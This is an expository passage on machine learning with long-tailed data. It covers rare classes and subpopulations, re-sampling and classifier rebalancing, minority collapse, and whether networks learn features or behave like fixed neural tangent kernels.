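# Generalisation to rare and unfamiliar examples in long-tailed learning: what learned representations can and cannot provide

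## Rare cases, features and kernels: the basic ideas

Long-tailed learning is the part of machine learning that deals with training data in which a few kinds of example are common and many are rare. Large collections of images and text nearly always look like this. Someone who gathers animal photographs from the web will end up with thousands of pictures of dogs and perhaps four of a particular beetle, but will still want the trained program to recognise the beetle. These programs are mostly deep neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels people have given the training examples. The goal is generalisation, which means accuracy on new examples, and it is usually poor for rare kinds of example.

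In a long-tailed distribution, each rare kind of example is negligible on its own, but there are so many rare kinds that together they make up a large share of the examples a model will be given.

### How much of the data is rare

The usual model of long-tailed data is Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the rth most common item is proportional to 1/r. With N distinct items, the item at rank r has probability 1/(r × H), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Word counts roughly follow this law. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. Given the count for "the", an exact fit would put "of" at about 34,990 and "and" at about 23,320.

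Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, takes as a numerical example a Zipf distribution over 50,000 kinds and a training set of 50,000 examples. H is then about 11.4, and the expected counts come out like this:

| Rank of the kind | Number of kinds | Expected examples in total | Expected examples per kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 12,850 | 1,285 |
| 11–100 | 90 | 9,910 | 110 |
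| 101–1,000 | 900 | 10,080 | 11 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 9,000 | 10,100 | 1.1 |
| 10,001–50,000 | 40,000 | 7,060 | 0.2 |

The ten most common kinds supply a quarter of the data, and the 49,000 kinds below rank 1,000 supply a third of it, at about one example each or fewer. By Feldman's calculation, about 17% of the sample consists of singletons, examples that are the only one of their kind in the training set. By the same calculation, about 37,000 kinds do not appear at all, and the next example drawn has about a 17% chance of belonging to one of them. Doubling the sample to 100,000 lowers that chance only to about 12%.

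Real datasets can be nearly this lopsided. iNaturalist 2018, a collection of wildlife photographs, has 437,500 images of 8,142 species, with between 2 and 1,000 images per species, according to *LIFT+* (2025). Benchmarks that researchers make by removing images from a balanced dataset are often less lopsided. CIFAR-100-LT is made this way from a set of small colour pictures in 100 classes. Each class is smaller than the one before it by a constant factor, and in a highly imbalanced version the largest class has 500 training images and the smallest has 5. Results on it therefore concern the upper part of the tail, not classes with one example or none.

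### Three kinds of difficulty

"Rare" can mean several things, and the remedies differ. A whole class may have few training examples, as pandas do compared with dogs. The class may be common but the input may belong to a rare subpopulation within it, such as a brown dove in a dataset where nearly all doves are white. The input may also contain a part, such as a word or an object, that never appeared in training.

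Rare classes are the easiest of these to measure because we can count their labels. Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, trained a small image network on the heavily imbalanced version of CIFAR-100-LT and tested it on 100 new images per class. Accuracy was 39.7% overall, 66.7% on head classes (those with more than 100 training images), 38.4% on the middle group, and 10.8% on classes with 20 or fewer. The overall figure describes hardly any of the classes, and it would be higher if the test images followed the same long tail as the training images. Head classes hold about four fifths of the training set, so if every class scored its group's average, the same network would score roughly 60% on such a test without doing any better on rare classes.

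Researchers therefore usually test on a balanced set, with equally many images per class, and report accuracy separately for classes with over 100 training images, with 20 to 100, and with under 20. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019) adopted both practices for their benchmarks in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*. The cut-offs are conventions, and the last group includes both classes with 19 images and classes with 2, which have little in common.

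Reporting results by class frequency does not reveal rare subpopulations within a class. Feldman models each class as a mixture of subpopulations whose frequencies are themselves long-tailed. Bird pictures, for instance, vary by species, by viewpoint, and by whether the bird sits in foliage or flies against the sky. The subpopulations need not match any category that a person would name.

Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, removed class rarity by giving each of 1,000 image classes exactly 114 training images. For the test set, they used the features of a separate, already trained network to sort each class's images into six clusters, and took ten images from each cluster. The network they trained got 57% right on the two most common clusters of each class, 40% on the middle two and 28% on the rarest two, with an average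 of 41.7%. A standard remedy for rare classes is to resample the data so that classes count equally. This did no better on the rarest clusters, scoring 27.6%, because the classes were already equal in size.

The clusters depend on how another network measures similarity, and an unusual view of an object may also be a hard one to recognise. Rarity and difficulty are also hard to separate in medical data. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist subdivide 643 hip fractures, of which a network had detected 98.1%. The network detected only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which were an eighth of the cases but about 7 of the 12 or so misses. But subtrochanteric fractures were rarer still, with 29 cases, and the network detected 95.7% of those. Luck may explain some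 of the difference, since one miss in 29 changes the rate by over three percentage points, but low frequency cannot be the whole explanation. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also point to subtle visual signs, and the network detected 90.0% of the fractures that the radiologist marked as subtle.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) separates these two causes, inherent hardness and imbalance, and gives a reason why imbalance alone does damage. Ordinary training minimises the average error over the training set, so a subclass that makes up 1% of the data gets 1% of the weight. For a certain family of distributions and a simple linear model, the paper shows that as the rare subclasses' share α shrinks towards zero, accuracy on the worst subclass shrinks at least as fast as α. Training that minimises the error on the worst subclass instead keeps that accuracy within order α of perfect, but it needs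 subclass labels, which are unavailable when the subpopulation is hidden.

Parts that never occurred in training are a harder problem, because reweighting the data cannot add them. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, study a simple case in which an input is a short list of features and the correct output is a weighted sum of them. Some features occur many times in training, some once and some never. Among the weights that best fit the training data, their learner picks the smallest, so it gives zero weight to any feature absent from training, whatever the true weight is. A new combination of two familiar features is much less of a problem, because the learner can add the weights it learned from separate examples. Average test performance rarely distinguishes these cases, because a test set drawn from the same source as the training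 data contains few examples of any particular unseen part.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, instead distinguish class imbalance, atypical examples and noise. An atypical example is a valid input unlike most others with its label, whether or not the label is rare. Noise means wrong labels and corrupted inputs. Any account of odd-looking training data should include noise, but a wrong label is not a rare case that a model should get right later.

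### Features and similarity

To work out what would help with a rare case, we need a way to tell which inputs are alike. A feature map, or representation, is a function φ that turns an input into a vector, a list of numbers that a simple classifier then uses. The standard measure of similarity between two vectors is their inner product, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For vectors of similar length, it is large when they point the same way and zero when they are at right angles.

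A kernel is a similarity function on pairs of inputs that equals the inner product of their feature vectors. *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) uses the notation k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩, where φ is the feature map. Many algorithms need only the similarities, so a program can compute k without writing out the vectors, even when they have infinitely many coordinates. Picking a kernel still means picking a feature map, if only implicitly.

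Two simple classifiers come up often. The nearest-neighbour rule gives a test input the label of the training example most similar to it in feature space. A linear classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the input's feature coordinates and picks the class with the highest score. In a deep network, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the second-to-last layer supplies the features and the last layer is a linear classifier on top of them.

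Everything then depends on φ, and words make the clearest example. The simplest way to feed words to a program is one-hot encoding, a vector with a single 1 that marks which word is present. With a vocabulary of three words:

- butter = (1, 0, 0)
- cheese = (0, 1, 0)
- beef = (0, 0, 1)

The inner product of any two different words here is 0, so butter is as similar to cheese as it is to beef. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out this drawback, which holds for a vocabulary of any size. Suppose the training set has one example labelled "dairy", which is "cheese", and one labelled "meat", which is "beef", and the test input is "butter". The nearest-neighbour rule gives a tie, because both inner products are 0. A linear classifier does no better. As *Distributed Representations for Compositional Semantics* (2014) puts it, "no information is shared across words", so training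 on "cheese" and "beef" changes only the weights on their own coordinates and not the weight on butter's.

A different feature map might use two coordinates:

- butter = (0.9, 0.1)
- cheese = (0.8, 0.2)
- beef = (0.1, 0.9)

The inner product of butter and cheese is now 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and that of butter and beef is 0.18. The nearest-neighbour rule therefore correctly labels butter as "dairy" with only one labelled example of dairy.

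Fixed features come from a feature map chosen before anyone sees the training data. The second map would be an example if a person wrote in its numbers by hand. One-hot encoding and any standard kernel also use fixed features. Feature learning adjusts the map to the data. If "butter" and "cheese" turn up in the same places in many common training sentences, a network can fit those sentences more easily by giving the two words similar vectors, and the similarity is then available for a rare sentence too. *Long-Tailed Learning Requires Feature Learning* (Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson, 2022) studies this with a data model built from food words. If "butter" had never occurred in training, its vector would be whatever the network's random starting weights produced.

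Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, make the general case for learning the map from inputs to features. They argue that kernel machines need a suitable similarity measure defined beforehand, and that with a generic kernel they mostly interpolate between nearby training examples. This works badly when a rare input has no neighbours. They also argue that methods that assign each input to a single region, such as nearest-neighbour rules, need on the order of N parameters or examples to distinguish N regions. Ten features that can be on or off in any combination can distinguish up to 1,024 patterns, and every example in which a feature appears helps train it. A rare kind of input may then be an uncommon combination of features that the model has already learned from common examples.

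Features that rare classes share with common ones can be misleading. Tang and colleagues give the example of tractors, a common class usually photographed in fields, and harvesters, a rare class that also appears in fields. A network that has learned to associate fields with tractors labels the harvesters as tractors.

One labelled example of a rare kind attaches a label to a single point in feature space, which a network can always fit by label memorisation, getting the example right only because it was in the training set. Whether the next example of the kind receives the same label depends on where the feature map puts it, and one or two examples are normally too few to shape the map. The criterion of success in *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) reflects this, since a long-tailed method works if it does better on a rare class than learning from that class's few examples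 alone would. The central question is therefore what a model must already have learned, from common classes or from earlier training, to classify the next example of a kind that has only one or two training examples.

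## Rare classes in image recognition, 2011–2025

Researchers in image recognition were trying to use common classes to help recognise rare ones well before deep networks became the standard method. Torralba, Murphy and Freeman (2004), in *Sharing features for multiclass object detection*, trained detectors for many kinds of object together, so that several classes could use the same visual feature. The number of features needed for a given accuracy grew only about logarithmically with the number of classes, so going from 10 classes to 100 would take about as many extra features as going from 100 to 1,000. Salakhutdinov, Torralba and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Learning to Share Visual Appearance for Multiclass Object Detection*, applied sharing to rare classes, so that a class with few training images could use appearance features from common ones.

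*Transfer Learning by Borrowing Examples for Multiclass Object Detection* (Lim, Salakhutdinov and Torralba, 2011) introduced a model that learned which training images to borrow from other classes and how to transform them, so images of some armchairs could help train a sofa detector. *Capturing long-tail distributions of object subcategories* (Zhu, Anguelov and Ramanan, 2014) reports that this raised average precision, a standard score for detectors, by about 1.4 percentage points.

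Zhu and colleagues gained more by sharing training images within a class. They found that the subcategories of an object are long-tailed too. Most people in photographs are standing, but the rest are in many different unusual poses, and articulated buses are much rarer than ordinary ones. Their method starts with a template built from one training image, finds the 50 or more images of the same class that best match it, and retrains on those. One image can serve several templates, so a three-quarter view of a bus helps train both the front-view and the side-view template. With 50 templates per class, average precision over 20 classes rose from 28.1% to 35.7%, and on the eight classes with the most varied appearance it rose from 12% to 25%. When they started from the same 50 templates but assigned each image to a single subcategory, average precision on those eight classes was only 13%.

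The feature map was HOG, a hand-designed summary of edge directions in each image patch. Fixed features therefore allow some transfer from common to rare cases, as long as they already put the right images close together. Zhu and colleagues thought the remaining limit was the shortage of training images for rare cases.

*The Devil is in the Tails* (Van Horn and Perona, 2017) tested deep networks on eBird, a large set of bird photographs, and found that transfer from common species to rare ones was "virtually absent", even though all classes train the same features, which ought to help them share more. Accuracy was excellent on species with many images, and adding more species hardly reduced it as long as each had enough images. But accuracy dropped steeply as the number of images per species fell.

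### Re-sampling and re-weighting

The usual response was to even out the training data. A network trains on small batches of examples, and re-sampling changes how often each class turns up in them. If class j has n_j training images and there are C classes, a common family of schemes draws from class j with probability

p_j = n_j^q / (n_1^q + n_2^q + … + n_C^q)

where q lies between 0 and 1. Setting q = 1 gives ordinary training, in which every image is equally likely. Setting q = 0 makes every class equally likely. On ImageNet-LT, a benchmark of 1,000 classes with between 1,280 and 5 training images each, the largest class comes up 256 times as often as the smallest when q = 1, 16 times as often when q = 1/2, and equally often when q = 0.

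Re-weighting leaves the sampling unchanged and multiplies each example's loss, the quantity that training reduces, by a factor that depends on its class. *Exploring Weight Balancing on Long-Tailed Recognition Problem* (Hasegawa and Sato, 2023) uses a class-balanced loss in which this factor is proportional to 1/n_j, where n_j is the number of training images in class j. Averaged over many batches, this gives the same objective as sampling every class equally often (q = 0). A milder version uses (1 − β)/(1 − β^n_j) with β just below 1. At β = 0.999, an image from the smallest ImageNet-LT class counts about 145 times as much as one from the largest, instead of 256 times. Another kind of loss sets a wider safety margin for small classes. The margin is inversely proportional to the fourth root of n_j, so the smallest class gets four times the margin of the largest.

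Over-sampling a rare class repeats its few images without adding new ones. According to *BBN* (2019), the network can then overfit those images, while under-sampling common classes discards data and causes underfitting across all classes. One compromise was to train on the data as they are and re-weight only towards the end. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) reports that this deferred re-weighting raised accuracy significantly but lacked a clear theoretical explanation.

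### Rebalancing only the classifier

Rebalancing might help because it improves the features, or because it moves the last layer's boundaries between classes. These explanations can't be separated when the whole network is trained together, so Kang, Xie and colleagues split training into two stages in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019). They first trained the whole network on the long-tailed data, trying several sampling schemes. Then they froze the features, reset the last layer to random weights and retrained it for 10 epochs (passes over the data), sampling classes equally.

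The table gives their accuracy on ImageNet-LT with ResNeXt-50, a standard image network. Classes are grouped in the usual way into many-shot (more than 100 training images), medium-shot (20 to 100) and few-shot (fewer than 20). The test set is balanced.

| Training | Many-shot (%) | Medium-shot (%) | Few-shot (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, ordinary sampling (q = 1) | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
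| Joint, square-root sampling (q = 1/2) | 64.3 | 41.2 | 17.0 | 46.8 |
| Joint, class-balanced sampling (q = 0) | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Joint, moving gradually from q = 1 to q = 0 | 61.9 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 47.2 |
| Features frozen after ordinary sampling, classifier retrained | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |
| Same start, but features and classifier both retrained | 55.4 | 45.3 | 24.5 | 46.3 |

Accuracy on few-shot classes rose from 7.7% to 27.0% without any change to the features. Training the features further in the second stage lowered accuracy for every group of classes, and a smaller learning rate recovered only part of the drop. Of the sampling methods compared in the first stage, ordinary sampling gave the best features for all but the many-shot classes.

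After ordinary training, classes with more images had longer weight vectors in the last layer, which can bias predictions towards those classes. A class's score is the length of its weight vector times the length of the image's feature vector times the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose an image from a rare class has a feature vector of length 1, with a cosine of 0.8 to the rare class's weight vector and 0.5 to a common class's. If the rare class's weight vector has length 1 and the common class's has length 2, the rare class scores 0.8 and the common class scores 1.0. The image is misclassified even though its feature vector is closer in direction to the rare class's weight vector.

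Kang and colleagues corrected this without retraining, by dividing each weight vector w by its length raised to a power τ between 0 and 1. At τ = 1, the rare class in the example scores higher, 0.8 to 0.5. With a tuned τ, this method gave 49.4% on ImageNet-LT, almost the same as retraining. Even discarding the classifier and assigning each image to the class with the nearest average training feature gave 47.3%, compared with 44.4% for the jointly trained network.

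Dividing by length also raised overall accuracy on the other two datasets. On Places-LT, which has 365 kinds of scene with between 5 and 4,980 images each, overall accuracy rose from 30.2% to 37.9%. Few-shot accuracy rose from 8.2% to 31.8%, while many-shot accuracy fell from 45.7% to 37.8%. On iNaturalist 2018, the wildlife collection, the overall accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained for 200 epochs rose from 65.8% to 69.3%, and accuracy was about 69% for each of the many-, medium- and few-shot groups of species.

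Kang and colleagues concluded that data imbalance "might not be an issue" in learning good features. According to *Feature Generation for Long-tail Classification* (2021), *BBN* found the same pattern, in which rebalancing during joint training damages the features and ordinary sampling damages the classifier. The view spread quickly, and the survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) lists it as a main observation of the field. Jiao (2024) still treats it as settled that the bias comes from the classifier, not feature learning.

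### Where the bottleneck lies

The experiments by Kang and colleagues do not establish that imbalance leaves features unharmed. They compared several ways of learning features from the same long-tailed images, and ordinary sampling worked best. Testing whether imbalance harms features would require a comparison with features learned from balanced data. The Places-LT network also started from features learned on the full, balanced ImageNet, so its results provide little evidence about features learned from long-tailed data alone. Later work made much greater use of pretrained image models.

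On ImageNet-LT, the retrained classifier was still much less accurate on few-shot classes (27.0%) than on many-shot ones (61.5%). This may be because the features of rare classes overlap, or because fewer than 20 images per class are too few to place a boundary, even if the features are good. *Feature Generation for Long-tail Classification* addresses the second possibility by keeping the features from ordinary training and generating extra feature vectors for rare classes, so that the classifier has more to train on.

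Hasegawa and Sato measured the features without a classifier, using Fisher's discriminant ratio, which compares the distance between class averages with the spread of each class around its own average. A higher ratio means that a linear classifier can separate the classes more easily. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100 with balanced test images, features trained with the ordinary loss had a ratio of 107 and those trained with the class-balanced loss had a ratio of 67, which supports Kang and colleagues on the best way to train features. On the training images, the ratio for the ordinary loss was about 28,700, because the network had clustered each class far more tightly there than on new images. These ratios cover all classes together, and some gap between training and test images is normal on balanced data too, so they are only indirect evidence about rare classes.

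The features were also easy to improve. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the test ratio under the class-balanced loss from 24 to 67. Switching between the two losses had a smaller effect. Retraining the last layer cannot produce this kind of gain because it leaves the features unchanged.

In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) gave each rare class five or six training images, then made the common classes 1,000 times larger without changing the rare ones. Accuracy on the rare classes fell. Many of their images were classified as common classes, so part of the fall is the classifier bias that Kang and colleagues knew how to correct. But *Geometry of Long-Tailed Representation Learning* (Yi, Yao and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2021 and 2022 in which the common classes dominated the feature space itself and the rare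 ones were crowded together. Where the features of two rare classes overlap, even a well-balanced classifier cannot tell them apart.

### Neural collapse and minority collapse

The explanation for the crowding starts with balanced data. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern called neural collapse, which appears when a network trains long past the point of fitting its training set. It has four parts:

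- The features of all training examples in a class converge to a single point, the class average.
- The class averages, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and spread as far apart as possible.
- Each class's weight vector in the last layer points the same way as its class average.
- The network's prediction reduces to choosing the nearest class average.

When the class averages are as far apart as possible, the angle between any two is 120 degrees for three classes, about 96 degrees for 10 and just over 90 for 100. For K classes, the cosine of this angle is −1/(K − 1). This arrangement is a regular simplex, in which every class has the same position relative to the others.

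Nobody could prove this for a full deep network, so Fang and colleagues simplified the problem. Their Layer-Peeled Model keeps the last layer and replaces everything below it with a free choice: the feature vector of each training example may sit anywhere. If w_k is the weight vector of class k, W stacks these vectors, and h_k,i is the feature vector of example i in class k, the model minimises

(1/N) × the sum over all N examples of L(W h_k,i, y_k)

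where L is the loss and y_k the correct label. Two limits apply. The average squared length of the weight vectors may not exceed E_W, and that of the feature vectors, with each class counting equally, may not exceed E_H. The limits stand in for weight decay. On balanced data, Fang and colleagues proved that every best solution for the standard cross-entropy loss shows neural collapse.

Fang and colleagues then made some classes larger. Suppose five majority classes have 5,000 examples each and five minority classes have 5 each, an imbalance ratio R of 1,000. The minority examples supply about 0.1% of the total loss, so telling two minority classes apart can barely reduce it. Because the lengths are limited, the best solution uses them to separate the majority classes. As R grows, the angle between the minority weight vectors shrinks, reaching zero at a finite threshold R₀. They call this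 minority collapse. From that point, the network gives every minority class the same probability whatever the input, so it can only guess among the five.

The features collapse along with the weight vectors. If two minority classes have identical weight vectors, the loss is the same function of the feature vector for both, so the best feature vector is also the same. Minority collapse also limits label memorisation. A large network could fit a few rare labels if its weights were free to grow, but with weight decay it may get them wrong even in training, and these errors add so little to the average loss that training does little to correct them.

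The threshold is lower when the length limits are tighter, which corresponds to stronger weight decay, and when there are fewer minority classes. The proof covers only the limit in which R grows without bound. The finite threshold comes from solving the model numerically and from experiments with two kinds of network, VGG13 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The predicted threshold closely matched the observed one for VGG13. For ResNet-18 with seven majority classes, full collapse needed a ratio of 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 on FashionMNIST, which left one and two images per minority class, respectively.

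ImageNet-LT has an imbalance ratio of 256, so its rare classes are probably crowded more often than fully collapsed. Weight decay also has a less simple role than the threshold suggests. Hasegawa and Sato cite a 2022 analysis by Thrampoulidis and colleagues in which suitable regularisation, including weight decay, prevents minority collapse, and they found in their own measurements that weight decay improved the features.

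### When the centres of rare classes merge

Yi and colleagues worked out the angles for features trained with another loss, the supervised contrastive loss, which has no classifier. It pulls together the feature vectors of examples with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels, with every vector scaled to length 1. Their main theorem covers one head class and K − 1 equally sized tail classes, with the head class ω times as large as each tail class.

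At the minimum of the loss, every class again shrinks to a single point, its centre. Let θ₁ be the angle between the head centre and any tail centre, and θ₂ the angle between two tail centres. Then

cos θ₂ = ((K − 1) cos² θ₁ − 1) / (K − 2)

When ω = 1 the two angles are equal and the centres form the regular simplex. As ω grows, most of the examples pushing on a tail example come from the head class. The tail centres move towards the side opposite the head, where they meet each other. Yi and colleagues give two cases with three classes and 50 examples in each tail class:

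| Examples in the head class | Head-to-tail angle | Tail-to-tail angle |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 149.19° | 61.63° |
| 5,000 | 180° | 0° |

If the head class also had 50 examples, both angles would be 120 degrees. A tenfold imbalance therefore halves the separation between the tail classes, and a hundredfold imbalance removes it. With K classes, the centres merge at a ratio of roughly 12.16 × (K − 1), or about 24 for three classes.

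For 10 classes the same formula gives about 109, and for 100 classes about 1,200. Long-tailed CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and usually a ratio of about 100, so the formula suggests crowding rather than a full merger. The formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes one giant class and many equal small ones, while class sizes in real benchmarks decline gradually. The theorem also assumes an encoder that can place features anywhere, a single batch holding all the data, and a temperature (a setting that controls how sharply the loss reacts to similarity) of exactly 1.

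Several methods push the tail centres back into a symmetric arrangement, but those centres come from only a few images. If the five beetle photographs in the training set all show the animal from above, their average may lie far from the average of all beetle photographs. Moving those five into the right place can then leave most other beetle photographs elsewhere, possibly on top of a head class. Yi and colleagues call this the distribution gap. *Orthogonal Uncertainty Representation of Data Manifold for Robust Long-Tailed Learning* (2023) identifies the same problem and adds that the boundaries for rare classes are especially sensitive to input noise.

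### Remedies and their gains

If imbalance causes the collapse, over-sampling should reverse it. In the Layer-Peeled Model, repeating each minority example R times, where R is the imbalance ratio, restores equal angles exactly. Fang and colleagues tried over-sampling on FashionMNIST at a ratio of 1,000, with six images per minority class. With five majority classes, minority accuracy rose from 20.3% to 57.2% for a VGG11 network and from 34.3% to 53.5% for ResNet-18. With seven majority classes, ResNet-18 improved only from 5.5% to 8.1%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever of four repetition rates did best on the test set. The best rate for these new images was never the 1,000 that in theory restores equal angles on the training images.

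Other methods set the last layer to a regular simplex before training, since balanced training ends in one, and train only the features. Hasegawa and Sato combine such a classifier with weight decay and a penalty on long feature vectors, then adjust the scores for class frequency after training. One standard adjustment subtracts a multiple of the logarithm of each class's frequency from its score. A multiple of 1 raises the score of the smallest ImageNet-LT class by about 5.5 relative to that of the largest. Hasegawa and Sato's method needs only one training stage and was more accurate than the two-stage method they had set out to explain.

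A symmetric classifier is of limited use if its weight vectors are not aligned with the features. Wang, Gao and Xie (2026), in *Space Alignment Matters*, found that under imbalance the class averages and the classifier's weight vectors point in noticeably different directions, even with methods designed to restore the simplex. They analysed an idealised case in which both sets form perfect simplexes but one is rotated by an angle α. When the noise variance σ² is small, the chance of error falls roughly as exp(−β/σ²), and the rotation multiplies the largest possible β by at most cos² α. A rotation of 30 degrees therefore reduces this maximum by at least a quarter, and one of 45 degrees by at least half. They tried three corrections: a penalty on the misalignment, a gradual rotation of the weights towards the class averages, and a filter that removes the part of each update that would increase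 the angle. Added to existing methods, these consistently raised accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

FeatRecon, by Yi and colleagues, also addresses the distribution gap. For each class, it estimates a cap on the sphere of feature vectors, defined by a centre and an angle, that should contain most of the class, including images absent from training. Estimates from only a few images are poor, so the method corrects the caps of tail classes with statistics from neighbouring head classes. It then fills the caps with synthetic feature vectors until the classes are equal in size, trains on the real and synthetic vectors together, and repeats the process. FeatRecon outperformed widely used long-tailed methods on the long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and on iNaturalist 2018. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning* (Lin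 and Yuan, 2025) also keeps the two stages of Kang and colleagues but changes how the first stage learns features.

The correction in FeatRecon assumes that a rare class varies in much the same way as the common classes near it. It applies the 2011 idea of borrowing from common classes to the spread of a class in a learned feature space. The correction should work well for a rare beetle among common beetles, and less well for a class that varies differently from every common class.

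## Neural networks compared with fixed kernels, 2018–2026

Methods for long-tailed image recognition assume that a deep network learns useful features from its training data. Beginning in 2018, work on very wide networks cast doubt on this assumption by showing that such a network can fit its training set while its features barely change. If ordinary networks worked the same way, they would in effect be kernel methods, and feature learning could not explain their success on common or rare classes.

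### The neural tangent kernel

Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network on input x, where θ is the list of all its weights and θ₀ is their random starting value. As long as training moves the weights only a little, a first-order expansion around θ₀ gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) has one coordinate per weight, which measures how quickly the output on x changes as that weight changes. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though usually not in x, so it is a linear model on top of the feature map φ(x) = ∇f(x; θ₀). These features are fixed because φ depends only on the architecture and the random starting weights, not on the training data.

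Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied the kernel that goes with this feature map:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

Two inputs are similar under K if adjusting the weights to change the output on one also changes the output on the other. This similarity controls training. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, a gradient step with learning rate η changes the weights by −η × Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀), where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ. Putting this into the expansion gives the effect on any input x:

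change in f(x) = −η × Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

Suppose η is 0.1 and the only training example has label 1 and current output 0. The output for a test input rises by 0.05 if its similarity to that example is 0.5, and stays the same if its similarity is 0.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) gave a closed-form result for repeated training steps in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. Let K(X, X) be the table of similarities between all pairs of training examples, and K(x, X) the list of similarities between x and each training example. If the network's initial output is zero, its prediction at the end of training is K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y, where y lists the labels. This is ordinary kernel regression, which can be computed without training a network.

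### Why very wide networks keep their features

The expansion is only useful if the weights really do stay close to θ₀. Consider a network with one hidden layer of n units, whose output is

f(x) = (1/√n) × Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x)

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function and the starting weights are random numbers of ordinary size. Because of the factor 1/√n, the derivative of the output with respect to any single weight is about 1/√n. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its derivative, so a typical weight also moves by about 1/√n, which changes the output by about 1/n. There are n units and their changes add up instead of cancelling, so the total change is about 1. With 10,000 units, each weight moves by about 0.01 and contributes about 0.0001. The output can therefore go from wrong to right while every hidden unit responds to its input almost as it did before training.

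Jacot and colleagues proved that as the width of every hidden layer in a fully connected network goes to infinity, the kernel at the start of training depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights, not on the random draw of weights. They also proved that in this limit the kernel stays constant throughout training. The lower layers still help to fit the data, they point out, because many tiny changes in their units have a significant combined effect. Lee and colleagues showed that the gap between a wide network and its linear approximation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the width, provided the learning rate is below a threshold.

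The limiting kernel of a fully connected network of any depth depends on two inputs only through their lengths and their inner product. With one-hot encoding, it makes all pairs of different words equally similar. Adding layers therefore cannot help with rare words unless the features change during training.

### Do practical networks behave like kernels?

Lee and colleagues compared neural networks with their linear approximations. In one experiment, they trained a wide residual network, a common type of image model, with 1,024 channels in each layer. Its outputs and accuracy closely matched those of its linear version when both were trained on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. They suggested that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks may be operating" in the regime where the linear approximation holds, although they thought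 some layers of modern networks might be far from it. Their experiments used small learning rates, which favour the approximation.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that scaling, rather than width, causes "lazy training", in which a model stays close to its linear approximation throughout. When the output of almost any smooth model starts at zero and is multiplied by a large number α, tiny changes in the weights produce large changes in the output, so the model can fit its data before its features change much. If the factor in the one-layer network is 1/n instead of 1/√n, each weight has to move by an amount of order 1, and the features can change however wide the network is.

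Chizat and colleagues then measured how much lazy training reduces performance. They widened two standard image networks, ResNet and VGG-11, to several times their usual width and trained each on CIFAR-10 twice, once normally and once with α set to ten million. They compared the results with published figures for two other methods that use fixed features.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
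|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, lazy | 55.0 | 56.7 |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| Hand-designed image features | not given | 82.3 |
| Random features | not given | 84.2 |
| Wide VGG-11, normal | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| Wide ResNet, normal | 99.4 | 91.0 |

The gap of about 30 points between lazy and normal training overstates the value of learned features. The lazy networks could not fit even their training images, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a linear problem that is hard to solve numerically. They also cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%. Random features did better still, and learned features beat them by 5 to 7 points on this dataset. Some of that advantage may come from data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), which the two other fixed-feature methods did not use. So normally trained networks did not behave like kernels in practice,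 but a good set of fixed features came fairly close to their accuracy.

### A single neuron that fixed features cannot approximate

A better kernel might close the gap seen in experiments like this. Separation results rule that out for particular tasks by proving that a network can learn some function with few resources, while every kernel in a broad class needs far more.

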